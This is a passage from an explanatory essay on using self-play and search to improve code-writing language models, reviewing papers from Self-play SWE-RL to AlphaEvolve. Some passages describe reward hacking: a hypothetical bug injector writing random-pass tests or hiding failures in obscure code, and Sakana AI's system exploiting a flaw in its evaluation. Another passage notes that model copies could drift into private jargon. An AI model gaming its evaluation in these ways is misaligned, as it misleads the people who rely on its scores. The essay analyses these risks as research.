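3. The bug patch changes enough files, and enough of those tests then fail.
4. Weakening the tests makes some of the failures disappear.
5. Every file in the bug patch contributes to the bug. The system restores one file at a time while leaving the others broken, and at least one failing test has to pass each time.

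If the injector broke the sorting function and also reworded a comment in another file, restoring the second file would fix nothing, so the fifth check would reject the bug. Together, the checks show that the tests can detect the bug and that a repair exists, since the original code passed those tests, but not that a developer would ever make such a mistake.

When the solver fails, its attempt becomes a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. The solver starts again with code that contains both the planted bug and its own unsuccessful changes. Many of the original bugs are missing code that the solver has to write from scratch, whereas failed repairs look more like the partly correct code that developers write. Wei and colleagues repeat this step only once, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

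### What the injector earns

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector earns −1 for a bug that fails the checks. For a valid bug, its reward depends on the solve rate $s$, usually over eight attempts:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

| Successful repairs out of 8 | Injector's reward |
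|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −0.125 |
| 7 | −0.575 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

For valid bugs, this reward equals Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The injector therefore still earns its highest average reward when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time.

### The gains and where they came from

Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks describe bugs in words, and the model had never practised with such descriptions in self-play.

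Wei and colleagues trained the comparison model, which learned from human bug reports and tests, on the same projects and with the same settings. The self-play model stayed ahead of it on both benchmarks throughout training. This is better evidence for self-play in software than Absolute Zero's puzzles, because the test problems came from real projects. The measurements are somewhat noisy, with a standard error of about two points on SWE-bench Verified. Self-play could also create many different bugs from one project, so its advantage may come as much from the number and variety of tasks as from who wrote them.

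The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Train only the injector | The model got worse at repairing bugs |
| Train only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play | Worse than full self-play |
| Ask for bugs without detailed guidance | The worst way of planting bugs, mostly producing trivial one-line changes |
| Tell the injector to delete substantial pieces of code | Better |
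| Tell it either to delete code or to undo past changes from the version history | The best |
| Reward the injector for any valid bug, whatever the solve rate | Almost no difference |

The last result is the most surprising, because the solve-rate reward was supposed to do the job of Go's equally strong opponent.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy number gives the injector too little information about what made a bug hard. For example, if the solver repairs a bug a quarter of the time, it will still fail all eight attempts about 10% of the time. The injector then gets −0.8 for a bug of nearly ideal difficulty. They add that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste some of the solver's training but don't harm it.

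The gains must therefore have come mostly from something else. They may have come from the new bugs the current model keeps producing, which would explain why training on saved bugs worked less well. But training on saved bugs also removed the practice of planting bugs, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. Running an untrained injector that kept writing new bugs would help separate them, but the paper doesn't include that test. Higher-order bugs complicate the question because they come from the current solver's failures and so adapt to it under either reward.

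The results are at least compatible with a simpler explanation than a contest between two roles, which is that real projects contain a lot of varied work that a computer can test, and the model learns from doing it. In the best method of planting bugs, the injector searched the version history for bugs that developers had fixed and put them back.

Variety seems to matter more than practising on the projects used in the test. Wei and colleagues tried training on 23 images of projects from the benchmarks, using versions older than any of the test problems. This is about as close as software gets to AlphaZero, which practised the same game it was tested on. Training on these images worked no better than training on a larger number of unrelated projects, probably because 23 images offered too little variety.

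### Why the researchers want only a little self-play

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues consider an extremely clever injector, which could write a test that ignores the code and passes at random a quarter of the time. Every solver would then have the solve rate that is best for the injector, and none could learn anything.

Requiring tests to give the same result every time wouldn't prevent this. The injector could write a test that passes or fails based on the text of the repaired program, so that each repair got a fixed but arbitrary result. If the injector couldn't change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program itself and make the rest of the code too confusing for the solver to find it.

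A less powerful injector could still keep producing one kind of task, as in Brown's example of ever longer multiplications. In software, it could keep hiding the same type of bug in increasingly confusing code. It could also chain moderately hard tasks together and vary how many it includes.

These strategies are theoretical, and the researchers think that even a superintelligent model might not find them if it didn't understand its own situation. Still, they conclude that self-play for code should stay shallow, with the injector remaining close to its original instructions and working from a large and varied set of real projects. More self-play brought a Go program closer to perfect play, but enough of it in this game would bring the injector closer to a strategy that teaches the solver nothing. The paper cites AlphaZero as its precedent, but its conclusion is a reason to doubt that self-play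 on code can simply continue.

They also advise against using self-play alone to improve a model's language. Two copies of a model can communicate well in jargon that nobody else understands, just as a closed team of engineers can fill its documents with private abbreviations.

The experiment couldn't show how much self-play is too much, because training became unstable and the model started to produce gibberish. Wei and colleagues suspect several causes, including poor settings, the length of the attempts and self-play itself. Until somebody fixes the instability, 150 steps of improvement are weak evidence of where the method would plateau.

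### Bugs that nobody would write

Self-play can go wrong even when the injector doesn't cheat, because its bugs can be valid and suitably difficult but look nothing like the mistakes programmers make. Tests can't detect this problem, since they only show whether a change broke the program.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with short Python functions. A Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters served as both the injector, which planted bugs, and the solver, which repaired them. The injector could make any change to the code, and it earned the full reward when the solver repaired a bug in 25% to 75% of attempts.

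A benchmark built to measure realism pairs each programming task with four broken programs. One is a correct solution in which a person planted a bug. Another is a language model's incorrect solution that a person edited without fixing. The other two are unedited incorrect solutions, one from Qwen2.5-Coder and one from gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model. All four share the same task and tests, so any difference in the results comes from the bugs.

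With ordinary self-play, the solver kept getting better at fixing the injector's bugs, but its success on the benchmark rose and then declined, most clearly on the bugs that people had written or edited. The researchers call this distribution drift. Using separate networks for the two roles didn't prevent it.

The proposed remedy anchors self-play to 900 reference bugs, 225 from each of the four sources. The solver practises on some of these as well as on the injector's bugs. The injector also earns a bonus when its change to the code resembles the reference changes. A model measures this resemblance by representing each piece of code as a list of numbers, with similar code getting similar lists.

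The table shows the percentage of bugs that each version repaired on its first attempt, for 127 tasks that weren't in the training data:

| Version | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen bugs | gpt-oss bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Solver training only, with reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
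| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, self-play made the model worse on human bugs, but in this table the self-play model scores 5.4 points higher on them than the original model. The researchers chose which stage of training to report by testing on a separate set of bugs from the same four sources, so the table doesn't show the later decline. Drift was therefore avoidable here, provided that realistic bugs were available for deciding when to stop training. The size of the damage is also uncertain. In the experiment with separate networks, the standard version of ordinary self-play repaired only 31.7% of the human bugs, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so far below 63.7%.

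Anchoring worked much better than either of its parts alone. Adding only practice on reference bugs raised ordinary self-play's average from 29.1 to 29.5, and adding only the similarity bonus raised it to 30.9. The reference bugs can't explain the whole improvement, because the solver-only version in the table also had them. Anchored self-play's lead over the original model grew from 10.3 points with one attempt per bug to 13.4 with ten. This suggests it learned to repair some programs the original model rarely could, rather than only needing fewer attempts.

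The evidence about human mistakes is weaker. Annotators planted the human bugs deliberately, so these weren't mistakes that programmers had made in their normal work. On these bugs, anchoring improved on ordinary self-play by only 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks. Most of its advantage came from mistakes by language models, which are easy to collect without human help if there are tasks and tests. When Choi and colleagues used only human bugs as references, the success rate on human bugs rose to 67.5%, but the average fell to 34.4%. Whoever chooses the references therefore influences what the model gets good at.

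### A hundred real issues and a teacher

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also applied self-play to whole software projects, but with far less computing than Meta used. It started from 101 issues that developers had already resolved, along with their fixes and tests. The issues came from 92 projects, none of which appear in the paper's benchmarks. The injector starts with the repaired project and plants a new bug in it.

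The first check was how many of these bugs a model could learn from. A version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters attempted 63 bugs four times each. It failed every attempt on 47 of them and succeeded every time on three. The usual training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model could learn nothing from these 50 bugs (79%), where all four attempts had the same result.

SWE-growth deals with this by adding a teacher, another language model that doesn't change during training. If the solver fails all its attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its own, the solver learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs. The solver then tries the bugs again and trains with reinforcement learning on those it now solves sometimes, but less often than the teacher does. The injector gets a reward whenever one of its valid bugs is useful for either kind of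 training.

The researchers also ran their own version of Self-play SWE-RL for comparison. TerminalBench 2.1 is a test of command-line work, which none of the methods trained on:

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play SWE-RL with a teacher | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

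In SWE-growth, Self-play SWE-RL gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, while Meta reported 7.8. The standard deviation between evaluation runs was 1.3 points, so the gain is barely distinguishable from noise. This is hardly a failed replication, though, because Meta used a different model and 512 graphics processors, whereas one round of SWE-growth's reinforcement learning used just nine bugs. At most, the result suggests that self-play on real projects needs a lot of computation before it helps much.

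Liang and colleagues point out that after one round, the solver could repair 20 of 688 benchmark problems that neither the teacher nor the original model had solved, which suggests it was doing more than copying its stronger teacher. Some of these successes were probably luck, since on a slightly larger set the solver solved 65 new problems but failed 44 that it had previously solved.

Their experiment with a weaker teacher is more convincing. This teacher solved 192 of the 688 problems and the original model solved 195, but the trained solver solved 208. A teacher can evidently help by being good at different problems, even if it isn't better overall.

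The researchers also tried larger collections of resolved issues and trained until the results stopped improving on a separate set of problems:

| Resolved issues at the start | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

With ten times as much human material, the plateau for bug repair rose by 1.3 points and the score for command-line work fell by 1.4. These differences are small, but we would expect them if bug repair and command-line work are partly separate skills. Unlike a program that plays stronger Go, which has improved at everything the game requires, a model that gets better at repairing bugs has improved at one part of software work.

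### New environments from old documents

A bug has to fit into an existing program, but *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model much more freedom. In the designer role, the model writes a complete interactive environment as a Python program, including its rules and scoring. In the agent role, it then acts in that environment over several turns. Some environments are puzzles or games, and others simulate software tools that the agent has to use to carry out a user's instructions.

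The designer's link to human material is a passage it reads before writing each environment. The passage comes either from a collection of web pages, physics forums and textbooks or from a collection of code and technical documentation, each containing 15,000 documents. The designer also receives some of its earlier environments that were good practice for the agent.

SPADE measures how much an environment can teach by giving the agent a hint. The designer writes a short hint for each environment, and its reward depends on

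$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e),$$

where $\bar r_A(e \mid h)$ is the agent's average score in environment $e$ with hint $h$, and $\bar r_A(e)$ is its average without the hint. In one environment, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. An impossible task gives a difference of zero because the hint doesn't help, and so does a task that the agent has already mastered.

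By this measure, a password puzzle that nobody could solve without help would look ideal if the hint gave away most of the password. The instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, and the difference counts for only 40% of the designer's reward. The rest depends on the agent winning about 40% to 60% of the time without help, which it could not do on such a puzzle.

The documents made the environments much more varied. By a standard measure of diversity, 100 environments from the full method were as varied as about 68 completely different ones. Without the documents, 100 environments were only as varied as about four, and at one point the designer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

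Liu and colleagues tested a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning:

| Version | Average of eight benchmarks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.2 | 43.2 |
| Full method | 58.3 | 47.3 |
| Without documents | 53.5 | 46.3 |
| Without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 | 45.7 |
| Fixed environments that GPT-5.5 wrote from documents | 53.0 | 42.6 |

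These scores are somewhat inflated for every trained version, because the researchers chose each version's best checkpoint by its average on the same benchmarks. Removing the documents lowered the LiveCodeBench score by only one point but lowered the overall average much more. In separate experiments with simulated tools, the same model gained between 3.6 and 13.9 points on three benchmarks. The main results don't include repairs to real software projects, so they can't show whether the method would help with that work.

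Unlike in Self-play SWE-RL, the choice of reward mattered here. When Liu and colleagues replaced the reward with one based on how far the agent's score differed from its recent average, the benchmark average fell from 58.3 to 55.9. The two results may be compatible, because an injector that changes a working project is likely to produce reasonable practice even with little guidance, while a designer that writes everything itself has many more ways to produce something useless.

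The designer was relatively free, but it also depended on people to choose the six skills its games should exercise, such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. With only two of those skills, the average reached 53.7.

### What people still have to supply

AlphaZero and the four newer methods needed very different amounts of human material:

| Method | What people supplied | What the model created |
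|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules | Every game |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Whole projects with their tests and version history | Bugs, and the scripts that run the tests |
| Anchored self-play | 900 programming tasks with tests and correct solutions, and half of the reference bugs in whole or part | Bugs in short functions |
| SWE-growth | 101 resolved issues with fixes and tests | Bugs in the repaired projects |
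| SPADE | 15,000 documents for each type of environment, and a list of skills for the games | Environments with their own scoring |

Self-play SWE-RL reduces human work the most among the methods that use real projects. One project can provide many bugs, and there is a lot of public code, so the supply may last a long time.

But the checks in Wei and colleagues' method require test files that were already in the project. Their claim to need no existing tests means that nobody has to point the tests out to the model. Since a project without tests can't produce a valid bug, the method works best where developers have already carefully written down what their software should do.

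Models will also continue to need new material from people because software keeps changing. A model that practises on old projects can't learn the details of a library released next year, or of a new tax rule that payroll programs have to follow. A program could add new projects to the collection, but people would still have to write them.

The three bug-repair methods share another limitation, which is that a repair only has to pass tests that the original code, or a developer's fix, already passed. A model could become faster than any human at this and find bugs that every expert misses. But it would get the same reward for restoring the old behaviour clumsily as for finding a much better design, and no task requires a feature that nobody has built yet. AlphaGo Zero could discover better moves than people had played because it was rewarded for any way of winning.

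SPADE's designer can set goals that have no existing solution, but it also writes the code that determines whether the agent has reached them. The automatic checks for its games confirm that the program runs and, for simulated tools, also examine whether the agent could satisfy each condition. People are still needed to judge whether anyone would want the result.

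## Whether search can improve programs as it improved moves

Repairing a planted bug only restores what the program did before. AlphaGo Zero kept improving because its search found better moves than its network would have chosen, and the network then learned to choose them. The equivalent for code would be to compare several ways of continuing a half-written program, find the best one and train the model to write it. Researchers have struggled to do this with language models. They have had much more success when they turned a narrow problem into a game or had a model rewrite complete programs.

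### Why text is harder to search than a Go board

A Go player chooses among at most 361 moves, while a language model typically chooses among about 100,000 tokens. Ten moves of Go therefore allow fewer than $4 \times 10^{25}$ sequences, but ten tokens, often less than a line of code, allow $10^{50}$. The model gives most of these almost no probability, so a search can ignore them. But far too many plausible lines of code remain for the search to try each one several times.

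Jang told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AlphaZero's kind of search is hard to apply to language models. The search learns which moves are good by returning to them, and its exploration bonus shrinks with each visit. A language model will probably never write the same continuation twice, so the visit counts stay at zero or one and are of little use to the search. Jang also suspects that the selection rule would be too greedy and would favour obvious next thoughts that don't lead to a solution.

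Many of the continuations are also duplicates. In Go, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a Go-playing program can easily recognise these duplicates and treat them as one. A sorting function can call its list `result` or `output`, and use one kind of loop or another, without changing what it does, but no general tool can always tell whether two programs behave identically. A search that treats such variants as different moves may use all its computation on a single idea.

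Unfinished programs are also hard to score. AlphaZero's network could estimate who was winning in the middle of a game, so the search didn't have to play every sequence of moves to the end. Half a Python function usually doesn't run, and a correct program and a faulty one may start with the same line. The search could have the model finish the function many times and count how often the result passes the tests. But evaluating 50 partial programs with 20 completions each would require generating and testing 1,000 programs, whereas AlphaZero needed only one pass through its network per position.

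DeepSeek tried a search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero while developing its R1 model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The model divided its answers into marked steps, and a value model trained in advance guided a search among them. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers that the search found, and repeated the process. To keep the search manageable, the team limited the number of continuations at each step, but the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. The value model was also hard to train, and its mistakes affected every step. DeepSeek concluded that search could improve a finished model's answers, but that using it to improve the model repeatedly remained a major challenge. The team added that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

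DeepSeek succeeded with a much simpler method. The model wrote 16 complete answers to each question, and the reward depended on the final result and on using the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, it began to check its work, abandon unpromising approaches and try others within one long answer. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown presents such reasoning as a general way for language models to use more computing on a problem, as AlphaGo Zero did through search. According to his 2026 slides, OpenAI's o1 reasoned for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours.

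### One good move among thousands

Long reasoning can replace the search that AlphaGo Zero did during a match, but it doesn't give the network a better target for every move in training, as search did. Jang learned how much such targets matter from a mistake in training his own Go program. For several weeks, he trained it to imitate the winner's moves in games it played against KataGo. The program improved until it won about half its games, then stopped improving.

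He explains the plateau with a simplified example. Suppose two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single unusually good move. The winner made 7,650 moves in its 51 wins, and training reinforces all of them equally. The program learns nothing new from the other 7,649 moves, and reinforcing them adds noise that obscures the effect of the good one.

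Language models that learn to code face the same problem when their only reward is for the complete program, but Jang doesn't think this makes learning impossible. Over millions of games the useful signal would emerge, especially if training compared each result with what the player could normally expect. Language models trained with rewards for complete answers have become excellent at programming contests. The lack of a target for every step should make learning less efficient, but it doesn't by itself limit how good a model can become.

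### Search that has worked with language models

One way around the obstacles is to search among complete programs instead of half-written ones, so that each position in the tree is a program and each move revises it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that search for code usually works this way, because tests can score a complete program. They think search helps most where a computer can reliably check the final answer.

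*ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for short Python problems. The search records why earlier attempts failed, including those in other branches of the tree. When it could run some of the tests, it beat direct generation on separate tests in 8 of 10 combinations of model and benchmark. It was less stable when it had only indirect signs of quality. Direct generation takes much less computing, though, so this comparison doesn't show that a tree is better than the same number of independent attempts.

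Search has also helped with real software projects. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Execution-Guided Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2026) describes CodePilot, which repaired 24.67% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite using a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Two existing methods repaired 19.33% and 16.67% with the same model. Tree search contributed 4.34 percentage points, or 13 bugs, more than any other component. This gain is useful but much smaller than the 2,130 Elo points that search added to AlphaGo Zero's network.

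The way a search chooses what to explore can determine whether more computing helps at all. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, applied AlphaZero's search to school mathematics problems, with each line of reasoning as a move. They then replaced the rule for choosing the next line:

| Tokens generated | AlphaZero's rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
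| 6,000 to 8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000 to 18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

With the old rule, the search kept returning to a few candidates and overlooked better ones. The new rule works like a knockout tournament. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it tries each candidate once, the best four twice more each, and the best two of those another four times each. At the smallest budget, both searches did slightly better than choosing the best of 32 separate answers, which took about 3,500 tokens and scored 53.4%. So searching among partial answers can beat independent attempts that use the same amount of computing, at least in mathematics. The experiment used Llama 2, a weak model from 2023 that doesn't reason at length on its own, so the advantage may not carry over to current models.

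AlphaZero used search during training, but few studies have done the same with language models, according to *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026). One exception is *DeepSearch* (2025), which used tree search to find better training examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size, and took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than longer training without search. This is evidence that search can reduce the compute needed to train on verifiable rewards, but nobody has shown that the advantage holds for large coding models.

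In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used search only in board games, where it already works. They trained game programs by self-play, turned the search records into written explanations of why one move was better than another, and trained a language model on these explanations. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, although this training covered only games. As with Absolute Zero, some of the gain may come from better use of what the model had already learned.

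### Matrix multiplication as a game

AlphaZero's method works much better when researchers can define small moves and an exact goal. DeepMind's AlphaTensor applied it to multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

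Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe how they turned the search for such methods into a game for one player. The state is a three-dimensional block of numbers, $\mathcal{S}$, which records the products that still have to be included in the answer. For 2×2 matrices it starts with eight ones and 56 zeros. Each move chooses three lists of small whole numbers, $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and subtracts their combined effect:

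$$\mathcal{S}_t = \mathcal{S}_{t-1} - \mathbf{u}_t \otimes \mathbf{v}_t \otimes \mathbf{w}_t$$

A move corresponds to one multiplication. The lists $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ specify which sums of numbers from the two matrices to multiply, and $\mathbf{w}$ specifies where to add the result. The game ends when the whole block is zero. The player loses one point per move, so the usual method scores −8 and Strassen's −7. If time runs out first, the player loses more points based on how much of the block is left.

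The checking is exact, because a block of zeros proves that the method works for all matrices of that size, which no set of examples could prove. AlphaTensor had more than $10^{12}$ possible moves per turn in most of the interesting cases, many more than the moves in Go or the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Its network proposed a sample of moves, and it searched only among those. AlphaZero's method can therefore handle a huge number of moves if the program can judge the remaining position well.

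AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. When the researchers rewarded it for speed measured on a particular chip, it found methods that multiplied large matrices 10% to 20% faster than commonly used ones.

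### Sorting code, one instruction at a time

AlphaDev applied the same approach to actual programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic command to the processor such as "compare these two numbers". The state contains the program so far and the contents of the processor's registers and memory after running it on test inputs. AlphaDev therefore had information about what an unfinished program had done, which is much harder to get from half a Python function.

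The reward depended on whether the program sorted its inputs correctly, and then on how short or fast it was. Tests can cover every case for very short lists. Three numbers have only 13 possible orderings, including ties, and five have 541. If a program only compares and moves numbers, passing a test of every ordering proves that it will sort any list of that length.

| Program | Instructions in the human version | Instructions in AlphaDev's version |
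|---|---|---|
| Sorts exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sorts exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sorts exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sorts up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

The developers of a C++ standard library adopted the new routines. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers, and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, which the library breaks into smaller pieces. AlphaDev shows that self-taught search can improve on code that experts had already optimised heavily. But the programs were only a few dozen instructions long, and their purpose could be stated in one sentence.

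### Proofs with a visible next step

AlphaProof comes closest to repeating AlphaZero's loop with a language model. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat a proof in Lean as a game. A move is a tactic, a line of text that gives Lean the next step to try, and the state is Lean's list of what remains to be proved. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

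In a proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, the induction tactic replaces the original goal with two smaller ones, the first case and the step from one case to the next. AlphaProof has to prove both, so its search scores the position by the harder one. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately and shows exactly what remains to be proved after each valid one, but there is no comparable list of what a half-written program still needs.

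AlphaProof's network learned both to suggest tactics and to estimate how many more a proof would need. It trained on about 80 million formal problems that another model had translated from about a million in ordinary language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the contest problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated millions of variants and trained on them before returning to the originals.

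A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 points in the same contest by reasoning in ordinary language within the official time limit. People had to grade their proofs, since Lean couldn't check them. Explicit tree search was therefore not the only way to reach this level of mathematics.

### Rewriting whole programs

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that doesn't need to define small moves or score unfinished work. It keeps a collection of complete programs and repeats four steps:

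1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write an evaluator that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program and shows it to a language model along with several others and their scores.
3. The model, a version of Gemini, proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and AlphaEvolve adds it to the collection with its score.

This kind of search is closer to breeding than to Monte Carlo tree search. Successful programs are more likely to become the starting point for later ones, and the collection also keeps some that differ from the current best so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

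AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google also used it to schedule work in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Another of its programs made an important routine for training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

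Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve doesn't learn from its search. The programs get better, but the language model that writes them stays the same until its developers train a new one. The savings AlphaEvolve found in Gemini's training help with training new models, but only a little so far.

Similar methods have continued to produce results in 2026. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that had to fit 27 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. By writing and repeatedly revising its own solver, the agent reached a sum of 2.68598, about 0.023% above the 2011 record of 2.68535.

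*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers, with uses in fusion energy and chemistry. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports efficiency gains of up to 290 times and says the agents used Lean to prove the algorithms correct. The 290-fold maximum applies to the efficiency of particular quantum operations, so it doesn't mean ordinary programs could become 290 times faster.

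### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has given successive Claude models the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small language model. It reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

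This is the largest gain in ordinary software among these cases. Anthropic compared different models on a fixed task, so the increase mostly measures how much better the newer models are at programming. It doesn't show that one model kept improving through search or self-play, as AlphaZero did. Anthropic also designed the task and ran the tests itself.

Speed-up factors can make progress look more open-ended than it is. If the original code took 100 minutes, the 2025 version took about 33 and the 2026 version about 2. A later model could reach a 100-fold speed-up by saving one more minute. The hardware also limits how fast the code can run, because the training still requires a certain number of calculations.

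### Exact scores and human goals

These successes all depended on a score that is hard to fake. AlphaTensor had to reach a block of zeros, AlphaProof's proofs had to pass Lean's checks, and anyone can check whether circles overlap. Scores for speed are easier to cheat, and a search that tries thousands of programs has thousands of chances to find a flaw in the evaluation. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had made some graphics-processor code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the code didn't do the required work, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation.

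Evaluation was also quick compared with finding out whether people like a piece of software. A sorting routine runs in a tiny fraction of a second. An evaluator could measure a payroll system's speed and compare its payments with known examples, but a company might need months to learn whether its staff found the system confusing.

People also chose what to improve. They had AlphaTensor look for methods that used fewer multiplications and AlphaDev look for a faster way to sort five numbers, and neither system could have chosen its own goal. Searches with a fixed goal avoid much of the difficulty that Bailey and colleagues had with useless theorems, because every improvement in the score is something the researchers asked for. But somebody has to find another goal when the score can't rise any further.

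Some of these problems may already be close to their best possible answers. For 3×3 matrices, AlphaTensor needed 23 multiplications, the same number as a method from 1976. Its record for 5×5 matrices in the simplified arithmetic was 96, and within days two mathematicians, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, started from its solution and reduced the number to 95. Researchers later found a method that needs 93 and works in ordinary arithmetic. They did not use a neural network, and AlphaEvolve only matched their result. The circle-packing record rose by less than 0.025%. We would expect gains this small near an optimum, but they don't prove that a better answer is impossible, since nobody knows the optimum for most of these problems.

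The larger gains came from code that people had spent less time optimising, such as the quantum algorithms and Anthropic's training task. Overall progress can therefore continue after it has stopped on older problems, as long as people can keep finding new problems and reliable ways to score solutions to them.
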